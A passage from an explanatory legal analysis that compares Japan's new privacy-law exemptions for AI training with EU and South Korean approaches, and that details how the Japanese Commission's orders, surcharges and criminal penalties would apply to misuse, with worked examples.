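Partly for this reason, European developers usually justify training on another basis, legitimate interests. The developer must have a lawful interest and show that it needs the data to pursue that interest and that people's rights don't outweigh it. People also have a right to object, whereas Sato has no comparable right against Koto Speech. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users in the EU. Meta had relied on legitimate interests and offered users a way to object.

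Legitimate interests aren't enough for sensitive data, which needs a separate exception. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. It would cover Sato's post about her illness but not a neighbour's post about it, whereas the Japanese collection exemption can cover both. Another exception covers statistics, but only on the basis of an EU or national law with suitable safeguards.

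The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws proposed in November 2025, would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI and give people an unconditional right to object. It would also add an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training despite efforts to keep it out. Developers would have to remove any such data they found or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the model from revealing it. This is close to what Japan's Commission told OpenAI in 2023, and much narrower than an exemption that lets a developer gather patients' accounts because it needs them.

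The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone from it. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject that change. The package will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

### South Korea's approval system

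South Korea passed its own provision for AI development on 20 August 2026, six weeks after Japan. Bang Eun-ju (2026) of ZDNet Korea described it in *Privacy Act Amendment Creating a Special Provision Passes the National Assembly*. A company may use lawfully collected personal information to develop AI, without removing or disguising anyone's identity, if anonymised or pseudonymised data would be inadequate, the project serves a public or social need, and the Korean privacy regulator approves it.

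Self-driving cars are the main example. Their software has to learn from pedestrians' movements and posture and from drivers' reactions, and hiding identities in the footage can destroy those details. South Korea had allowed some projects of this kind, including work against telephone fraud, under a temporary scheme that normally lasted two years and at most four. The new provision makes this option permanent.

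The regulator must decide within 30 days, or 15 if it has already approved something similar. For sensitive information and other high-risk data, the company must assess the risks beforehand and plan how to reduce them. The company must also describe the project in its privacy policy. The regulator publishes information on how the system is being used.

The Korean regulator published a draft decree with the details on 23 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 4 January 2027, according to Newspim's *Draft Decree on the AI Development Exemption* (2026). Companies would have to name a person responsible for the data and destroy the data once they no longer needed it, according to Segye Ilbo's *Companies Must Designate a Responsible Person When Using Personal Information for AI* (2026). The newspaper's follow-up, *Way Opens to Use Personal Information in AI Development*, adds that high-risk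 projects would have to strictly control who can see and use the data. The Korean law takes effect on 9 March 2027, probably a year or more before the Japanese exemptions.

### Four differences

| | Japan's exemptions | European Union | South Korea's provision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose permission is needed? | Nobody's, though a provider must agree to share | Nobody's under legitimate interests, but people can object | The regulator's |
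| Is sensitive data covered? | Yes; a developer collecting it directly may take only what is public | Only under a separate exception | Yes, after a risk assessment |
| What must the output look like? | It must not be about any individual | Aggregate data under the statistical provision; no fixed form under legitimate interests | No output test among the conditions Bang lists |
| Who checks? | The organisation first, the Commission afterwards | The developer first, regulators afterwards | The regulator before the project starts |

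South Korea requires prior review of projects, which the Japanese government refused to do. The 30-day deadline suggests that such review needn't be slow, although the Korean regulator hasn't yet shown that it can meet the deadline. The Korean system covers only projects with a public or social need, while the Japanese exemptions are also open to commercial projects, such as a supermarket's analysis of how to sell more detergent. Reviewing every such project would take far more staff than Japan's Commission has.

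Japan is stricter, however, about what the trained model contains. A developer there might lose its right to use the data if its model memorises records about individuals. A Korean company with approval doesn't appear to need a model free of such information, so memorised records alone would not undo its right. The Korean route may therefore be safer for a developer whose model needs detailed images of real people, even though it takes longer to start.

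A company that trains one model for all these markets has to comply with each market's law. A web crawl collects data about people in Osaka, Seoul and Paris together, and a notice under Article 30-2 doesn't affect a European's right to object under the GDPR. If the developer can't tell which data is about Europeans, it will have to offer everyone a way to object or risk breaking European law. Japanese users might then get a choice that the APPI doesn't give them.

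## Penalties for misusing the exemptions

An organisation loses the protection of an exemption if it breaks one of the conditions. For example, a supermarket that shares purchase histories without publishing the required notice breaches Article 27(1) by sharing personal data without consent. A recipient that uses those histories for advertising breaks the limits in Article 30-2. The Commission will be able to order either company to stop and, for some breaches, to take the money the company made. These powers matter more because the government ruled out checks before a project starts.

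### Commission orders

The Commission has hardly ever issued orders, and Uga blames the strict conditions in the current law. Normally the Commission can issue an order only if a business has ignored a recommendation and serious harm is imminent. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it can skip the recommendation only in limited cases, such as when an infringement has already occurred.

The amendment lowers both thresholds. Once a business has ignored a recommendation, the Commission needs only a risk of serious harm to issue an order. If that harm is imminent, it can issue an order without first making a recommendation. Suppose the Commission learns on a Friday that an analytics firm will sell customers' purchase histories on Monday. Today it would generally have to first recommend that the firm cancel the sale, then wait for a response, but under the amendment it could prohibit the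 sale that same day.

An order can also require a business to tell people about a violation or announce it publicly. Watanabe expects the Commission to be able to specify whom the business must contact, when, and what it must say. Some customers might first learn from such a notice that the business had their records.

The Commission can also ask companies that assist a violation, such as web hosts and cloud providers, to take steps to end it. Baker McKenzie writes that the Commission may "require" this, but Watanabe and colleagues describe it as a request and say it is still unclear how far a company must comply. Uga would have preferred a power to issue orders to these companies too. Uga would also have dropped the recommendation stage, because nobody can fully erase personal information once it has spread online, and officials could still give informal guidance first.

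These powers will achieve little if the Commission keeps using them as rarely as before. According to Watanabe's summary, some upper house members doubted the Commission's independence because the minister responsible for it is also the digital minister and so controls both "the brake and the accelerator".

Disobeying an order is a crime, but a business that obeys is not punished under that rule. Until now, it could also keep what it had earned before the order. The surcharge is meant to take away that profit.

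### What triggers a surcharge

The surcharge, in Articles 148-3 to 148-17, is an administrative payment and not a criminal fine. It will take effect with the exemptions and won't apply to earlier conduct. The Commission can impose it only if all of these conditions are met:

- the business committed a violation listed in the act and received money or something else of value for it;
- it failed to take due care to prevent the violation;
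- the violation affected more than 1,000 people;
- the harm to their rights was not minor.

The listed violations include sharing personal data without consent, obtaining personal information by deceit or other improper means, and giving it to someone who is likely to use it for illegal acts or unfair discrimination. The list separately includes misuse of data obtained under the exemptions. The table shows how the list, as Watanabe describes it, applies to breaches of the exemptions.

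| Conduct | Is it a listed violation? |
| --- | --- |
| A provider shares data without a notice or written agreement | Yes, as sharing without consent |
| A recipient uses the data beyond the published purpose | Yes |
| A recipient unlawfully passes the data on | Yes |
| A developer uses sensitive information scraped under the collection exemption for advertising | Yes |
| A developer scrapes sensitive information without publishing a notice | Apparently not |
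| A recipient's poor security leads to a leak | No |

The fifth row leaves a gap for developers that publish no notice. They can't rely on the collection exemption, so they breach Article 20(2) if they collect sensitive information without consent. That breach isn't on the list, and neither is the ordinary offence of using personal information beyond its stated purpose. A developer that publishes no notice and uses scraped information for its own advertising may therefore avoid a surcharge that it would have faced if it had published one. The Commission could try to close the gap by treating the scraping as improper acquisition, but it would have to show more than a missing notice.

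### How the Commission calculates the amount

The surcharge equals what the business received for the violation, or for agreeing to stop it. Payments for stopping could include the fees a website charges people to remove records it has posted about them. The surcharge doesn't depend on the business's total turnover. Baker McKenzie describes it as equal to the amount received, which suggests that a business can't deduct its costs.

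The calculation is simple when a company sells a list, but much harder when an online shop misuses exempt data to send its own customers better-targeted offers. The shop's sales may rise, but some of those customers would have bought the goods anyway, and none of them paid for the misuse itself. Watanabe expects the main disputes to be about which gains a violation produced. The Commission has yet to set out its method.

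A business that has already paid a surcharge will pay more next time, and one that voluntarily reports its violation will pay less. Watanabe doesn't give the percentages. Japan's law against misleading advertising has similar rules, which raise the surcharge by half for a repeat offence within ten years and halve it for a company that reports itself.

The full surcharge only removes a business's unlawful gain, so any reduction lets the business keep part of that gain. The reduction may still be worthwhile under the exemptions, because outsiders can seldom see what a recipient does with its data.

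### An example: selling 50,000 purchase histories

Suppose a supermarket gives an analytics firm the purchase histories of 50,000 customers under the sharing exemption, to train a model that forecasts demand. The firm trains the model, then sells the histories to an insurance marketer for 400 yen each, or 20 million yen in total.

The sale breaks the ban on passing the data on. The firm's managers planned it, so they can't say they took care to prevent it. It affects far more than 1,000 people, and insurers could use the records to guess who is ill, so the harm is probably not minor. The surcharge would be 20 million yen before any adjustment. In the table, one fact changes at a time.

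| Change | Surcharge | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The data covers 900 people | None | The violation must affect more than 1,000 people |
| The firm gives the data away and gets nothing in return | None | There is no gain to take |
| A sales manager forges an approval and gets around careful controls | Possibly none | The firm may have taken due care |

All three versions are still unlawful, and the Commission could order the firm to stop and to tell the customers. The Commission will also have to specify in its guidelines when several sales count as one violation, because a firm could split its sales to stay within the 900-person limit. If the firm sold 900 histories a week for a year, the Commission would presumably want to count them together.

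"Nothing in return" has to be literally true. If the marketer gave the firm free advertising instead of cash, the firm would still have received something of value.

In the third version, the firm received the 20 million yen because its manager deceived it. If its controls were good enough, the surcharge rules would let it keep the money, although the supermarket might sue for breach of contract. The firm would need to show that the controls worked in practice, for example through access logs, staff training and earlier requests it had refused. Watanabe reports that the government will judge due care case by case, considering the size of the business, the nature and amount of the information and how the business handles it. The same approach protects a developer whose finished model reveals something about individuals despite reasonable precautions.

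The people behind the sale could also face prosecution. Supplying a database of personal information for improper gain is already a crime, and the amendment extends the offence to supplying one to cause harm. Watanabe and colleagues give the new maximum penalty as three years' imprisonment or a fine of 5 million yen, but Watanabe's later newsletter on the promulgated act gives two years or 1 million yen. The amendment also makes it a crime to obtain personal information for either purpose through fraud, violence, threats or interference with the holder's control of it, which could include bypassing access controls.

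The surcharge's 1,000-person threshold does not apply to any of these crimes. But Uga says penalties for breaking administrative rules hardly function in Japan, because police and prosecutors are too busy with ordinary crime. That was one reason for introducing the surcharge.

### When the recipient lied to the provider

The exemption covered the supermarket's transfer only if the firm would use the data solely to create statistics. If the firm meant to sell the histories from the start, the supermarket may also have committed a listed violation by sharing personal data without consent.

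An upper house member raised a similar case on 17 June 2026, in which a provider signs an agreement after the recipient says it will develop AI within the exemption, but the recipient builds profiles of individuals and a searchable AI system. The head of the Commission's secretariat replied that the outcome would depend on the facts. A provider that had taken due care would probably not have to pay a surcharge, the head said, while one that had simply accepted the recipient's explanation might (Watanabe reports the exchange).

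For the supermarket, then, a clause in the agreement promising proper use is not enough. Watanabe advises providers to keep several kinds of record:

- the recipient's written statement of its purpose, the data it needs, its organisation and its ability to process data confidentially;
- evidence that the provider reviewed this statement;
- an agreement that limits use, allows audits, requires the recipient to report problems, and lets the provider demand corrections or end the arrangement;
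- the results of regular checks, after the transfer, that the recipient's work matches its public notice.

If the firm asks for phone numbers to forecast detergent sales, the supermarket should ask why as part of its review and record the answer. If the firm's website later advertises "profiles of individual shoppers", the supermarket would have to investigate, because continuing to send data would be hard to reconcile with due care. The October draft only recommends keeping such records, but a provider without them will have little evidence to show the Commission if something goes wrong.

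The surcharge would depend on what the supermarket itself received. If the firm paid 5 million yen for the histories, the supermarket's surcharge would presumably be 5 million yen, even if the firm resold them for 20 million. A hospital that provides scans for free may not face a surcharge, and in that case the surcharge gives it no financial reason to check the recipient. The hospital could still face an order, and its doctors could face questions about confidentiality.

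### Security failures and deterrence

In the upper house, the Communist Party's group objected strongly that the surcharge doesn't cover security failures, which cause most serious leaks. The government answered that such failures range from deliberate misconduct to carelessness, so penalising them all would be too harsh. It also said it would be hard to calculate how much a company had saved by neglecting security (Watanabe).

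The first reason doesn't explain why the surcharge excludes even deliberate or gross neglect. The second applies only because the government chose not to base the surcharge on turnover, which wouldn't require estimating savings. Uga points out that a company could cut its prices by spending too little on security, lose its customers' data and still keep the savings. That would be unfair to competitors that spent properly.

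The lack of a surcharge for poor security is particularly important for the sharing exemption, which lets an ordinary company hold identified medical records. If the company leaves them on an unprotected server and hackers copy them, the Commission can order improvements but can't impose a surcharge.

Opposition members also said the amounts would be too low, especially for very large companies. A surcharge that only takes back the gain leaves violations profitable on average if some offenders escape. Suppose the analytics firm thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught. Its expected surcharge is 4 million yen, so it can still expect to keep 16 million of the 20 million yen. The surcharge would have to be five times the gain to remove the incentive at that rate.

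A company that is caught could also lose its clients, and its managers could go to prison. But these risks may not deter a company that expects the Commission's small staff to miss the sale.

Expert witnesses suggested considering surcharges based on turnover, as in the EU, where the maximum for serious violations is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 500 billion yen, 4% would be 20 billion yen, a thousand times the surcharge in the example. Uga notes that European and Chinese regulators often impose fines far below the maximum, but says a high maximum still deters companies because they have to plan for the worst. The government replied that very large surcharges might discourage Japanese companies from using data. That risk seems small for deliberate sales, but it is more serious for a hospital unsure whether its project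 counts as statistics creation.

### No collective lawsuits

The surcharge doesn't compensate anyone. The 50,000 customers could sue the analytics firm, but few would find a lawsuit worthwhile because Japanese courts have usually awarded only a few thousand yen per person for leaks of ordinary customer details.

Collective lawsuits could have addressed this, but the Commission dropped them from its plan. An expert panel had examined them alongside the surcharge and reported in December 2024, according to a timeline from the Commission's secretariat.

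Uga attributes the decision to opposition from business and considers the fear of excessive litigation unfounded. Under existing consumer law, organisations file about five injunction cases and about one case to establish liability to a group each year. Uga argues that private lawsuits are needed to make up for the Commission's small staff and the limited surcharge.

The small number of cases supports Uga's point about excessive litigation, but also suggests collective lawsuits would add only a little enforcement unless consumer organisations had more money. Still, one successful case could matter to thousands of people. Both Diet committees asked the government to keep studying the idea.

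### Companies without assets in Japan

The Commission can have a surcharge order delivered to a company abroad through Japanese consular officials. If the company has property in Japan, the authorities can seize it to collect the payment. The government admitted that collection is difficult when the company has none, and said it would rely on more staff and cooperation with foreign regulators (Watanabe).

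The Commission can therefore act much more easily against a large American developer with a Tokyo office than against a small data broker that operates entirely overseas. If the broker received Japanese data under the sharing exemption and sold it, the Commission might find it easier to act against the Japanese provider of the data. That would stop further transfers from the provider but wouldn't recover the data or the broker's profits.

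### A small start, with a review every three years

The government called the surcharge a "small start", which it said was unavoidable because Japan's privacy law has never had a surcharge before. It said it would use the three-yearly reviews under supplementary Article 14 to consider whether the amounts and conditions are right, and accepted that a review could include security failures.

The lower house committee asked for clear guidelines so that businesses would not be too afraid of the surcharge. The upper house committee asked for clear guidelines without giving that reason. It also asked the government to consider changing the surcharge amounts in future and to keep reviewing the conditions that limit who has to pay.

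According to Watanabe, the government plans to judge how the system is working partly by the number of recommendations and orders the Commission issues. Few orders could mean companies are obeying the law, or that the Commission is missing violations. To tell which, the Commission would have to inspect some recipients at random, including those nobody has complained about.
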